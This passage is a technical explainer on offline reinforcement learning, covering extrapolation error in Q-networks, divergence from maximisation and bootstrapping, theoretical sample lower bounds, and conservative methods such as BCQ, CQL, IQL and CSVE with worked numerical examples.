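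An estimate in the middle of the range is just as ambiguous. A network may output 0 because it trained on thousands of games with similar, balanced positions, or because the position is so unfamiliar that its features are weak and the biases produce the average. The network needs another output to distinguish the two cases. Some of the networks that Kang and colleagues trained also predicted a standard deviation, which increased on unfamiliar inputs, but the AlphaZero loss does not train such an output.

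Comparing several networks' outputs does not reliably reveal errors far from the training data. Rocha and colleagues tested groups of networks on a function whose exact rule they knew, and found that the groups made confident but wrong predictions on inputs far from the data, possibly because networks trained on the same examples continue similar trends.

The last step of the calculation makes extreme estimates easy to reach. To keep v between −1 and +1, a value head can apply the function tanh to the output u of its last layer. Tanh is steep around zero and nearly flat further out, where it *saturates*:

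| u | v = tanh(u) | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 2.3 | 0.98 | 99% |
| 4.6 | 0.9998 | 99.99% |

Suppose u, the input to tanh, should be 0 in an even position and is usually between 2 and 3 in clearly won ones. An error of 2.3 in an even position is then no larger than the ordinary difference between the two, but it moves the predicted chance of winning from 50% to 99%. Doubling the error adds less than one percentage point, so it is hard to tell from a prediction of 99% whether the error in u was moderate or enormous. The same is true of a sigmoid output, which runs from 0 to 1.

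Saturation also slows down learning from mistakes when the loss is the squared error (z − v)², where z is the game's result. The correction to u has size 2 · |z − v| · (1 − v²). If the player loses (z = −1), the correction is 2 when v was 0, but only 2 · 1.98 · 0.04, or about 0.16, when v was 0.98. The worse prediction receives a correction about a thirteenth as large. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, does not have this problem.

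Saturation does, however, keep the error in v from ever exceeding 2, whereas the error of a Q-network with an unrestricted output has no limit. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto and colleagues imposed a similar limit by clipping the next-state values in the training targets to the range found in the data, and the jumps in the robot's value estimates subsided.

### Maximising Q-values outside the data

Linear extrapolation does particular harm when a policy looks for the action with the highest value. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) describes the problem in terms of the *convex hull* of the recorded actions in a state, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In the earlier example of motor forces, the hull is everything from 0.2 to 0.4. The experiment first trained Q-networks on datasets from simulated robots, with only recorded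 actions in the targets. It then found the actions that maximised the learned Q-values and measured their size as a fraction of the largest possible size:

| Task | Recorded actions | Maximising actions | Maximising actions, with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
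| Four-legged robot, very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

This happens because an action is a list of numbers, each confined to a fixed range, so the possible actions form a box. A linear function on a box always has a maximum at a corner, and the largest possible actions are also at the corners. If the learned values rise in even one direction away from the data, maximising them pushes the action to the edge of what the robot can do. The size of these actions alone does not prove that they were bad, since a strong push is sometimes right, but the data provided little evidence either way.

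Layer normalisation keeps the values bounded, but it made almost no difference to which actions had the highest values. Both can be true because values outside the data can level off slightly above the best recorded value, which leaves the maximum outside the data. The same study found that layer normalisation worked better when the researchers also multiplied all rewards by a large constant. In a two-dimensional test with a factor of 100, training on points inside the data had less influence on points outside it, so the values there rose less.

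### What to expect from a rare board position

In Go, testing whether a position lies in the convex hull of the training positions does not separate rare positions from common ones. An AlphaZero-style network receives the board mostly as grids of zeros and ones, with one grid marking Black's stones and another marking White's. A list of zeros and ones is never a weighted average of other such lists. An average of zeros and ones is 1 only if every entry is 1, and 0 only if every entry is 0, so every list in the average would have to be identical to the result. Every new position therefore lies outside the hull, however ordinary it is.

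Linear growth cannot continue without limit either, because no entry on the board can exceed 1. Features inside the network can still go beyond their usual range, for instance if one adds up signals along an unusually long chain of stones. Linear extrapolation could then produce an extreme value, which the saturating output would turn into a nearly certain prediction.

In self-play, the player to move eventually wins from about half of all positions, so the average training target is close to 0. If reversion applies here and the features fade in positions unlike the training data, the value head should return a value near 0, which means a 50% chance of winning. Kang and colleagues did not test board games, and they leave algorithms for multistep decisions, such as Q-learning, to future work.

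But the features may not fade in a rare position that arises in legal play. Game networks are typically convolutional, so they apply the same small pattern detectors all over the board. A short stretch of a cyclic group looks like a stretch of any other connected group, so the detectors should respond to it as usual. The network would then output whatever value those features normally produce, which could be extreme in either direction. The hypothesis that Go engines miscount the liberties of cyclic groups describes an error of this kind. Reversion seems more plausible for a board of randomly scattered stones, where even the local patterns are unfamiliar.

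Testing these predictions requires positions known to be clearly won or clearly lost, because 0 is the correct value for an even position. If reversion dominates, the network's values for both kinds should move toward 0 as the type of position becomes rarer. If familiar features dominate, some of those values should stay extreme and have the wrong sign. The positions should not come from an opponent who chose them to defeat the engine, because a search for failures can find exceptions to either pattern.

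## How maximisation and bootstrapping spread the error

In Q-learning, a wrong value for one unseen action can affect many other values through the training target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The maximum favours estimates that are too high, and bootstrapping copies them into the values of earlier states, though either operation can make errors worse without the other.

### Maximisation

Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 0, and the estimate of each action's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No single estimate is biased, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. This bias grows slowly with the number of actions, from 0.85 for three to 2.51 for a hundred, and is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors.

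The bias also depends on how similar the actions' values are. If one of the ten actions is worth 5 and the rest are worth 0, the maximum nearly always picks the right action, and almost no bias remains. Maximisation therefore inflates values most where the actions are equally good. The choice of action doesn't matter in such a state, but the inflated value does harm later when it enters another state's target.

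Missing data make the errors larger for some actions than for others. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0. Nine have accurate estimates, but the tenth is unseen and its estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 5. Half the time the error is negative, and the maximum is 0, which is correct. Otherwise the maximum equals the error. The maximum is therefore about 2 too high on average, entirely because of the unseen action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup warn that maximisation can turn extrapolation error into a persistent overestimate in this way.

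### Bootstrapping

In the earlier example, the unseen action b in state s kept its initial value of 5, although its true value is 0. The state before s therefore had a learned value of 0.9 · 5 = 4.5, even though its own data were complete. The correct value for that earlier state is 0.9 if the learner then takes the recorded action a in s, which is worth 1.

The same thing happens to every state on the way to s:

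| Steps before s | Learned value | Value under the best policy | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4.05 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 0.35 | 1.39 |

Discounting shrinks the error with distance. With γ = 1, the usual choice for board games, it would not shrink at all.

The copied error can also cause bad decisions in states where every action is in the data. Suppose the state just before s has a second recorded action, which ends the episode with a reward of 2. The learner moves to s instead because it values that action at 4.5, then takes b and receives no reward.

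Bootstrapping would be harmless here without the maximum. If the target used the value of a, the action the behaviour policy took in s, it would be 0.9 · 1 = 0.9. An outcome target would also be 0.9, because the recorded episodes continued with a.

Maximisation and bootstrapping together can produce much larger errors than either one alone. In an endless task where every reward is 0 and each state has ten actions that all lead to the same next state, every true value is 0. If the new estimates in each round of learning miss their targets by fresh, independent standard normal errors, taking the maximum adds 1.54 to the average estimate B. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, B settles where B = 0.9 · (B + 1.54), which is just under 14, or about nine times the bias from a single maximum. With γ = 0.99, it settles at about 152.

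### How shared weights create a loop

The errors in these examples eventually stop growing, but in a neural network they may not, because an update that raises Q(s, a) also changes Q(s′, a′), which is part of the target. If Q(s′, a′) rises enough, the target rises faster than the estimate.

A model with a single weight w is enough to show this. Suppose the estimate for a recorded pair is w and the estimate for the unseen pair that follows it is 2w. The reward is 0, the true values are 0, and γ is 0.9. The target for the recorded pair is then 0.9 · 2w = 1.8w. With a learning rate of one half, each update multiplies w by 1.4:

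| Updates | Recorded pair | Unseen pair | Target | Gap between target and estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.52 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 3.92 | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 57.9 | 52.1 | 23.1 |

Every update moves the estimate toward its target, yet the gap between them keeps widening. Data on the unseen pair would stop this. For example, if the dataset included the pair ending the episode with a reward of 0, training on it would push w down five times as hard as the first pair pushes it up. Gulcehre and colleagues call the process a "vicious loop" and prove that it can make gradient descent diverge to infinity.

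Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, worked out when the loop occurs in real networks. Let G(x′, x) be the influence of x on x′, meaning how strongly an update on the pair x moves the estimate for the pair x′. With one recorded pair x, followed by x′, the values diverge if

γ · G(x′, x) > G(x, x)

In the example, the left side is 1.8 and the right side is 1. With many recorded pairs, each side becomes a matrix of influences, and the values diverge if the left matrix minus the right has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. This result assumes that the highest-valued actions and the pattern of influences have stopped changing. Yue and colleagues saw both settle in simulated robot tasks, but they do not know why.

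The theory made accurate predictions. When the researchers varied the discount factor, values eventually passed a million in the runs with a positive largest eigenvalue and in no others. For a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that the reciprocal of the value error falls linearly to zero, at which point the values become infinite. A line fitted to steps 450 to 500 reached zero at step 605, and the network did break down there. With Adam, a more common optimiser, the values of a three-layer network grew with the cube of training time, matching the polynomial growth the theory predicts.

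An update to a ReLU network can change its output more at distant points than at nearby ones. In a two-layer network with two inputs, Yue and colleagues found that an update that slightly changed the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much. They attribute this to the network's linear behaviour far from the data. The highest-valued actions also tend to lie at the edge of the possible range, where an update on the recorded data changes the estimates most.

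With layer normalisation, the influence was instead greatest at the updated point and faded with distance. In a walking-robot task, layer normalisation kept the values stable, while weight decay and dropout, two common regularisation methods, did not. Neither the data nor the algorithm changed, so this supports the view that the network's generalisation drives the divergence. However, the analysis leaves out a standard safeguard, which is to compute the targets with a slowly updated copy of the network.

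The loop is more likely when data are scarce. Most benchmark datasets contain whole episodes, so the state that follows one recorded step is usually the start of another, and training corrects its value directly. Yue and colleagues removed this correction by keeping only a random sample of individual steps. When they kept 1% of the steps, the values diverged in every offline method they tested, including those designed to prevent divergence.

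### Two learners with the same data

In practice, a learner can fail on data that are good enough for another learner of the same design. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup showed this with a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy network to output the action with the highest estimated value, so the policy network takes the place of the maximum. They trained agents on three datasets without letting them collect any experience of their own:

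| Dataset | Source of the data | Result for the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Every step from a million steps of training another agent, with strong random noise added to its actions | Worse than the other agent, with highly unstable values |
| Concurrent | The experience of an agent training at the same time for a million steps, with weaker noise | Worse than the other agent in every trial, with diverging values |
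| Imitation | A million steps by a trained expert | It soon abandoned the expert's actions and failed to learn, and its values diverged rapidly |

The final-buffer result shows that a large and varied dataset may not be enough. In the imitation experiment, the data contained only expert behaviour, so the agent had no evidence about what happens after bad actions, and its value network overrated some of those actions.

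The concurrent experiment is the most informative, because both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data. The agent that chose the actions learned well and had stable value estimates. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup attribute the other agent's worse results to differences between the agents' initial policies. The agents started with different random weights, so they would have overrated different actions. When the acting agent tried an action it overrated, the result entered the shared data, but the actions the other agent overrated might never appear there.

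Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this design, which they call "tandem" learning, in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An active agent played Atari video games, and a passive agent with different initial weights trained on the same batches of data in the same order. Both used Double DQN, a version of Q-learning that reduces maximization bias. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents assigned the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of the recorded states, on average.

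In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training. These growing overestimates therefore can't explain the failures in the other games. An agent can play badly even with moderate values if they rank the actions wrongly.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested the role of bootstrapping by computing the passive agent's targets with the active agent's networks, so that both agents received identical targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but its scores improved only a little, and it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. The researchers conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it. This is compatible with the findings of Yue and colleagues, whose theory explains why values diverge but not every case of bad play.

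A second series of experiments removed the difference in initial weights. The researchers trained an agent normally, copied it, and froze the original. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on those games. The copy started with a good policy and learned from data generated by that same policy, yet its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The collapse also occurred when the copy trained only on outcome targets, which involve no maximum and no bootstrapping. Its predictions became accurate for the actions that the frozen agent usually took but were poor for unusual ones. The copy took a maximum only when choosing an action, and this favoured the unusual actions that the network overrated. Outcome targets thus stop errors from spreading between states during training, but they do not remove the errors in the network's predictions for unusual actions.

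Several variations of the experiment suggest that missing actions cause the problem. The passive agent did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions. Randomness in the game, which does not add new actions to the data, made no substantial difference. Training the passive agent more often on the same data made it worse. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the data in the passive agent's batches came from its own experience, and disappeared when half did.

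The gap also depends on the network. In small control tasks, it was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. In the Atari games, the passive agent matched the active one when it shared all but the last of the active agent's layers and trained only its own last layer.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that, without strong additional constraints, deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed dataset. That may be too broad. They note that earlier research trained strong Atari agents offline on all 200 million steps of a training run, whereas their own agents learned from a buffer of the latest million. But in their experiments, a somewhat larger buffer mostly delayed the passive agent's decline.

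### How acting corrects overestimates

An agent that collects its own data tends to choose the actions it overrates, and so to test and correct the errors most likely to affect its decisions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup note that extrapolation error can even be useful in this setting, because it encourages the agent to explore unfamiliar actions.

An offline agent learns from fixed data, so its preference for an overrated action does not make the error any more likely to be corrected. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) still treats the resulting overestimation as a central difficulty of the field.

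Acting does much less to correct underestimates. In the earlier case where b is worth 10 but is estimated at 0, a greedy agent always takes a and never learns about b. Random exploration can help: if the agent picks at random one time in ten, it takes b on 5% of its visits and will soon discover the reward. But if the reward comes only after ten underrated actions in a row, each with a 5% chance, the agent will reach it about once in ten trillion attempts.

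States that the agent never reaches receive no direct correction, whether their values are too high or too low. These errors may be harmless as long as the agent stays away, but they begin to matter if something such as a disturbance or an opponent brings it there.

Even an action that the agent tries often can keep a wrong value for some time. If it leads to an overrated state, its bootstrapped target is still too high, and the correction has to start at later states and work backwards. *DisCor* (2020) addresses this by estimating the error in each target and giving less weight to steps with unreliable targets. Corrections may also be temporary, because a neural network can forget what it learned from old experience. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup warn that extrapolation error may return for this reason even after an agent has collected enough data.

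### When good coverage is not enough

The experiments leave open whether a better algorithm could learn reliably from the same kind of data. Theoretical results show that in some tasks no algorithm can, even if the dataset has good coverage in a standard sense and the learner's class of functions contains the correct values.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study tasks with H steps in which d known numbers, called features, describe each state-action pair. The correct Q-values of every policy are weighted sums of these features, so the learner only has to find the weights. The data cover all directions in the space of features equally well. If H is 1, ordinary regression solves the problem with a modest number of samples. They prove that for longer tasks, any algorithm can need on the order of (d/2)^H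 samples to get even a rough estimate of one policy's value.

In the task they construct, each step has d/2 ordinary states and one special state that is missing from the data. The features make the special state's value always √(d/2) times the value of an action that leads from the ordinary states to the next step's special state. With d = 8, this factor is 2, so an error in the last step's values doubles at every earlier step. After ten doublings, an error of 0.001 grows to more than 1.

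The only useful evidence is the reward in the last step, which is either +1 or −1. In one version of the task, the two rewards are equally likely and the policy is worth 0. In the other, the average reward is 1/1,024 and the policy is worth 1. Telling the two versions apart takes on the order of a million samples, and each additional step multiplies that number by four.

*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (2020) gives a simpler example with two states and one feature. The data contain only the step from the first state to the second, which gives no reward. They cover the only feature, and a linear function can represent the correct values, because the first state's value is γ times the second's whatever the reward in the second state is. But the data do not include that reward, so they cannot determine the function's weight or the value of either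 state, however many times the step appears.

Coverage of features is thus weaker than coverage of states. Wang, Foster and Kakade show that learning becomes feasible if the data are close enough to what the policy would encounter, or if the function class meets a stricter condition called *completeness*, under which a Bellman update of any function in the class produces another function in the class. A modest number of samples is also enough if the learner can run its own policies and record the returns, which an offline learner cannot do.

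Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues obtained a negative result with much better coverage in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). Their data include every state-action pair that any policy can reach, each with at least one-sixteenth of the highest probability that any policy gives it at any step. The learner also knows that one of just two functions gives the correct values for every policy. Even so, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, so a thousand times as many states makes this minimum ten times as high.

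The problem would be easy if the dataset left out states that no policy can reach. The learner chooses once between a known payoff and a move to a random state in a hidden group. States in the group lead to a reward with probability 1/4 in one case and 1/2 in the other, and the known payoff lies between the values of moving in the two cases. The dataset mixes steps from the group with steps from similar, unreachable states. Half of the states belong to the group in the first case and a quarter in the second, so the overall proportion of rewarded steps is 1/8 in both. To tell the cases apart, the learner has to work out which states belong to the group. This requires several samples from the same state, which are rare when there are many states.

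A related construction gives a slightly weaker bound when all the data come from policies acting in the task. Both are worst-case results, so they do not show that typical tasks are this hard. They also depend on random transitions. In deterministic tasks, efficient learning is possible if the data cover every reachable state-action pair and the function class contains the correct value function.

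## Batch-constrained and conservative Q-learning

An offline learner can limit the harm caused by gaps in its data, though it cannot fill them. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) compares only actions that resemble recorded ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) allows any action but lowers the values of actions the data do not support.

### Choosing among familiar actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed BCQ in the paper that named extrapolation error. For small tasks, their only change to Q-learning is to take the maximum in the target over just the actions that the data contain for the next state. In the earlier example, the data contain action a, worth 1, but not action b, worth 0. The table entry for b keeps its initial value of 5, but no target or decision uses it, so the state before s gets its correct value of 0.9.

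Batch-constrained Q-learning has a proven guarantee for deterministic tasks with a *coherent* dataset, in which every recorded next state is also the start of a recorded step unless the episode ended there. Any collection of complete episodes is coherent. Under these conditions, for every state in the data, the algorithm finds the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. This policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy and can be better. Suppose one episode leads from A through B to a reward of 0, and another leads from C through B to a reward of 1. The learned policy can go from A through B to the reward of 1, although no recorded episode did.

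The guarantee does not extend to tasks with random outcomes, where a few lucky attempts can still inflate an action's learned value.

A robot's motor forces vary continuously, so the same action hardly ever occurs twice in the same state. BCQ therefore replaces the list of recorded actions with a *generative model*, a network that proposes actions like those in the data. The model is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a recorded state and action into a code, a short list of partly random numbers, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the action from the state and the code. Training also pushes the codes toward a standard normal distribution, so that the decoder can later turn random codes into actions that the behaviour policy might have taken in a given state. Fujimoto and colleagues keep each number in the code between −0.5 and 0.5 so that the proposals stay close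 to recorded actions.

A second network, the perturbation network, adjusts each proposed action within a small fixed range to raise its estimated value. This lets the policy choose actions beyond those proposed without having to sample a very large number of proposals.

Two Q-networks, Q₁ and Q₂, then evaluate the adjusted proposals. Both train on the same target:

r + γ max [0.75 · min(Q₁, Q₂) + 0.25 · max(Q₁, Q₂)]

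The outer maximum is over ten adjusted actions proposed for s′. Suppose the two networks' estimates are 4 and 4 for one action, and 8 and 2 for another. The second has the higher average, 5, but its weighted value is 3.5, below the first's 4, so the target uses the first. The formula is meant to penalise actions that lead to rare or unseen states, where the two estimates are more likely to differ.

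BCQ chooses an action by drawing ten proposals, adjusting them and taking the one with the highest Q₁. It would imitate the data if it drew only one proposal and made no adjustment, and it would become ordinary Q-learning if both the number of proposals and the size of the adjustment were unlimited.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on simulated robots, using the three kinds of dataset on which DDPG had failed and a fourth containing 100,000 steps by an expert that acted at random 30% of the time. BCQ matched or outperformed the behaviour policy on all four, and its value estimates remained stable. Only behavioural cloning, which imitates recorded actions without estimating values, did better on the pure expert data. When they allowed larger adjustments on the expert data, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable.

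BCQ depends on its generative model. With slightly different settings, the method sometimes became unstable after 750,000 training steps on one robot. The researchers suspect that the model had generated actions unlike the recorded ones.

### The CQL objective

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the choice of actions free and change the loss instead. For each state s in the data, let β(a) be the fraction of recorded steps from s that use action a, and let μ(a) be the action probabilities of a policy whose values the method should lower. CQL minimises

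κ · [Σ μ(a) Q(s, a) − Σ β(a) Q(s, a)] + ½ Σ β(a) [Q(s, a) − y(s, a)]²

averaged over the states in the data. Here y is the usual bootstrapped target, and κ sets the degree of pessimism. The first sum lowers Q on actions that μ favours, the second raises it on recorded actions, and the last term is the ordinary squared error.

In a table, each entry can change independently, so the minimum is easy to find. The derivative with respect to Q(s, a) is κ(μ − β) + β(Q − y). Setting it to zero gives

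Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − κ · [μ(a)/β(a) − 1]

CQL therefore lowers the value of an action that μ takes more often than the behaviour policy did, and raises the value of one that μ takes less often. Suppose that the behaviour policy did try b, in 10% of the steps from s, that μ picks a and b equally often, and that κ is 0.1:

| Action | β | μ | Target | Change | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
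| a | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.044 | 1.044 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The learned value of a is slightly too high, but the policy μ as a whole gets a value of 0.322, below its true value of 0.5. In general, the average reduction for μ is κ Σ (μ − β)²/β, which is positive unless μ and β are identical.

Kumar and colleagues also analyse a simpler version without the term that raises the values of recorded actions. In the example, this version lowers both action values, to 0.944 and −0.5, and the policy's value falls to 0.222. Including the term makes the estimate less pessimistic but overrates some individual actions.

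In practice, μ has to follow the learned policy as it changes. The most common variant chooses the μ that maximises the average Q-value plus a bonus for spreading probability evenly across actions. This makes μ(a) proportional to exp Q(s, a), and the first sum in the loss becomes log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth version of the maximum. For two actions with Q-values of 5 and 1, it is about 5.02, so minimising it mostly lowers the value of whichever action currently has the highest Q-value.

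### What the lower bound covers

The simpler version of conservative Q-learning gives a lower bound on Q(s, a) for every action. The full version gives a lower bound only on V(s), the average of Q over the policy's own actions, when μ, the distribution of actions whose Q-values are penalized, equals the policy. Both bounds hold for every state in the data but don't cover states outside it.

If the recorded transitions represent the task exactly, any positive κ is enough. Otherwise, κ must outweigh the sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of records, and the bounds hold only with high probability. The derivation also assumes that the data include every action in each recorded state. If the policy changes during training, the proof requires it to change slowly. Kumar and colleagues extend the analysis to linear functions and some neural networks, but leave a full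 treatment of deep networks to future work.

Even where the bound holds, it can be far below the true value, because each state's target contains the lowered values of later states. If the average reduction is 0.1 at every step of an endless task and γ is 0.99, the reductions add up to 10.

### An untried action under CQL

If b is missing from the data, β(b) is 0 and the formula for the table divides by zero. The loss still lowers b, because the first term includes every action, but no squared error holds its value in place. Starting from values of 1 for a and 5 for b, with κ = 1 and a learning rate of one half, the log Σ exp variant produces these values:

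| Updates | Q(s, a) | Q(s, b) | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | b |
| 1 | 1.49 | 4.51 | b |
| 5 | 1.81 | 2.76 | b |
| 9 | 1.59 | 1.51 | a |
| 18 | 1.26 | −0.02 | a |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | −5.2 | a |

After nine updates, the greedy policy correctly chooses a. The estimated value of b falls past its true value of 0 at about the eighteenth update and keeps falling, ever more slowly, until training stops or a preset limit applies. The estimate goes from 5 too high to about 5 too low.

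If b were really worth 10, the data and every number in the table would be the same. The greedy policy would still take a, which would be the wrong decision. No offline method can value b correctly in both cases, because the data doesn't distinguish them.

Pessimism therefore lowers unsupported values without making them correct. For a single agent this is usually safer than leaving them unchanged, because the policy tends to choose overrated actions, whereas underrating an action only makes it miss an opportunity. The benefit depends on having a well-supported alternative such as a. If every action in a state is unsupported and pessimism lowers all their values equally, their ranking and the policy's choice stay the same.

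### How CQL performed

Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with earlier methods on D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods on data from a single policy. Its advantage was largest on mixtures of random and expert behaviour. On these mixtures, CQL scored 110.5 with a one-legged hopper and 91.1 with a two-legged walker, while the next best method scored 11.1 and 2.7. In medium-sized mazes, where a policy has to combine parts of different recorded routes, CQL scored 61.2 and 53.7, while the best earlier method scored 0 and 8.

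The results on a robot hand were less consistent. With human demonstrations of a pen-turning task, the better of two CQL variants scored 55.8, against 34.4 for behavioural cloning. On a dataset made partly by imitating those demonstrations, behavioural cloning scored higher, with 56.9 against 40.3 for CQL.

Trained on 1% of another agent's experience in Atari games, CQL scored 14,012 in Q\*bert, while the best alternative scored 384. With 10% of the experience, CQL came second in two of the five games.

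The researchers also compared each method's predicted values with the returns its policy achieved. The table gives the prediction minus the return for three hopper datasets. BEAR, the method from the 2019 paper that introduced the term "bootstrapping error", keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL without raising recorded actions | Minimum of 20 Q-networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
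| Medium and expert behaviour | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium behaviour | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

Only the two versions of CQL underestimated the returns in all three cases. Taking the lowest of 20 estimates was not pessimistic enough, presumably because all 20 were far too high. These figures are averages over states in the dataset, so they do not measure how accurate the values are for unseen states.

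Restricting the policy can also leave errors in the Q-function. On expert hopper data, the highest value that BEAR's Q-function gave to any of several random actions exceeded its value for the recorded action. This gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. With CQL, the recorded actions generally had the higher values.

### Learning without evaluating unseen actions

*In-sample* methods train the value function without evaluating unseen actions. The best-known is implicit Q-learning (IQL), which uses an asymmetric squared error to approximate the maximum over recorded actions. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which V(s) moves toward the target r + γV(s′). The squared error is weighted by τ if the target is above the estimate and by 1 − τ if it is below.

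Suppose half the recorded steps from a state have a target of 1 and the other half a target of 0. With τ = 0.5, the best estimate is the average, 0.5. With τ = 0.9, it is 0.9, close to the value of the better action. But if a single action produced both targets by chance, the estimate is still 0.9, although the action is worth only 0.5.

IQL then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving exponentially more weight to those it estimates are better than average. An unseen action such as b gets no weight, however high its estimated value is.

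*One-step* methods estimate the value of the behaviour policy, using the recorded next action in each target, and then improve the policy once. The improvement step must still restrict the policy, or it may pick unusual actions whose values the network overestimates, as in the experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues.

Mao and colleagues list total scores of 735 for the one-step method, 719 for IQL and 709 for CQL across twelve locomotion datasets. Across six maze datasets, the one-step method scored only 113, compared with 392 for IQL and 218 for CQL. A likely reason is that a one-step method values each state by what the behaviour policy did next, so a better route found late in one episode does not raise the values of earlier states in another.

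### Unseen states

None of these methods trains on states outside the data. If the agent reaches one, BCQ's generative model still proposes actions, but its training data contains no examples from that state. CQL applies no penalty there, so its Q-values depend on how the network generalises.

Mao and colleagues collected 50,000 states by using a trained CQL policy to control a simulated running robot, then compared them with states from the dataset. The policy tended to visit states outside the dataset, and an agent trained with live experience gave those states extremely low values.

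Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply CQL's idea to V instead of Q. Their method, CSVE, lowers V on states that the learned policy is predicted to reach and raises it on states in the data. In a table, the solution is

V(s) = y(s) − κ · [d(s)/d_B(s) − 1]

where d is the distribution of the predicted states and d_B is the distribution of states in the dataset. With κ = 0.1, a state that makes up 3% of the predictions but only 0.1% of the data loses 2.9 points. To obtain the predicted states, a learned model of the environment takes one step from a recorded state with an action from the current policy. Low values then surround the data on all sides.

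CSVE guarantees only that the average of V over d is a lower bound, whereas CQL's bound holds separately at each state in the data. The guarantee also requires every state in d to occur in the data, so it covers rare states but not missing ones. In practice, the penalty also affects unseen states. On fifteen locomotion datasets, CSVE averaged 74.8, compared with 67.4 for CQL and 76.7 for a more computationally demanding method that uses many networks. Chen and colleagues still keep the policy close to the recorded actions, because CSVE gives no guarantee about the values of unseen actions.

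Mao and colleagues instead train the policy to return to familiar states. Their method, SCAS, adds random noise to a recorded state s, and the policy chooses an action in the altered state. A learned model predicts the next state, and training reduces the distance between that prediction and the recorded next state s′. Each recorded step is weighted in proportion to exp(k[V(s′) − V(s)]), so steps that increase the value more get more weight. With k = 1, a step that increases the value by 2 gets about 7.4 times as much weight as one that leaves it unchanged.

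SCAS had the highest total in Mao and colleagues' comparison, with 810 on the locomotion datasets and 411 on the mazes. When they added random noise to the robots' actions during testing, SCAS did better than CQL at every noise level and lost less performance as the noise increased.

This method changes how the agent acts in unseen states, but it does not show that the value estimates for those states are correct. It can prepare the agent only for states that the added noise produces, which lie near the data. Mao and colleagues note that tasks with discrete actions, such as board games, would need a different way of altering states. An opponent could also choose moves that keep the agent from returning to familiar positions.

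### The cost of pessimism

Chen and colleagues argue that CQL is often too pessimistic in practice. Several recent methods are designed to keep its protection while rejecting fewer good actions.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) penalises fewer actions, lowering values only for those beyond the robot's physical limits. It uses larger rewards and layer normalisation to make values decrease in the region between the recorded actions and those limits. An unseen action that lies between recorded ones can then keep a high value.

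*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) addresses the way reductions add up over time. Its targets sum the recorded rewards over several steps of an episode and use a learned value only at the end. Peng's Q(λ) takes a weighted average of such targets over all possible lengths, and each additional step multiplies a target's weight by λ. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary bootstrapped target, and λ = 1 gives the outcome target. In the endless task where reductions of 0.1 per step added up to 10, λ = 0.9 would lower the total to about 1.1.

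The resulting values are closer to those of the behaviour policy. Kim and Oh show that their method performs at least as well as that policy. The method also scored higher than earlier single-step methods on D4RL.

Wang and colleagues argue most directly against uniform penalties. Their method, DOSER, tries to separate good unseen actions from bad ones. It uses *diffusion models*, networks that learn to remove noise from data. DOSER adds noise to an action, uses one model to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. A large difference suggests that the action is unlike those recorded in similar states. DOSER tests states in the same way with a second model.

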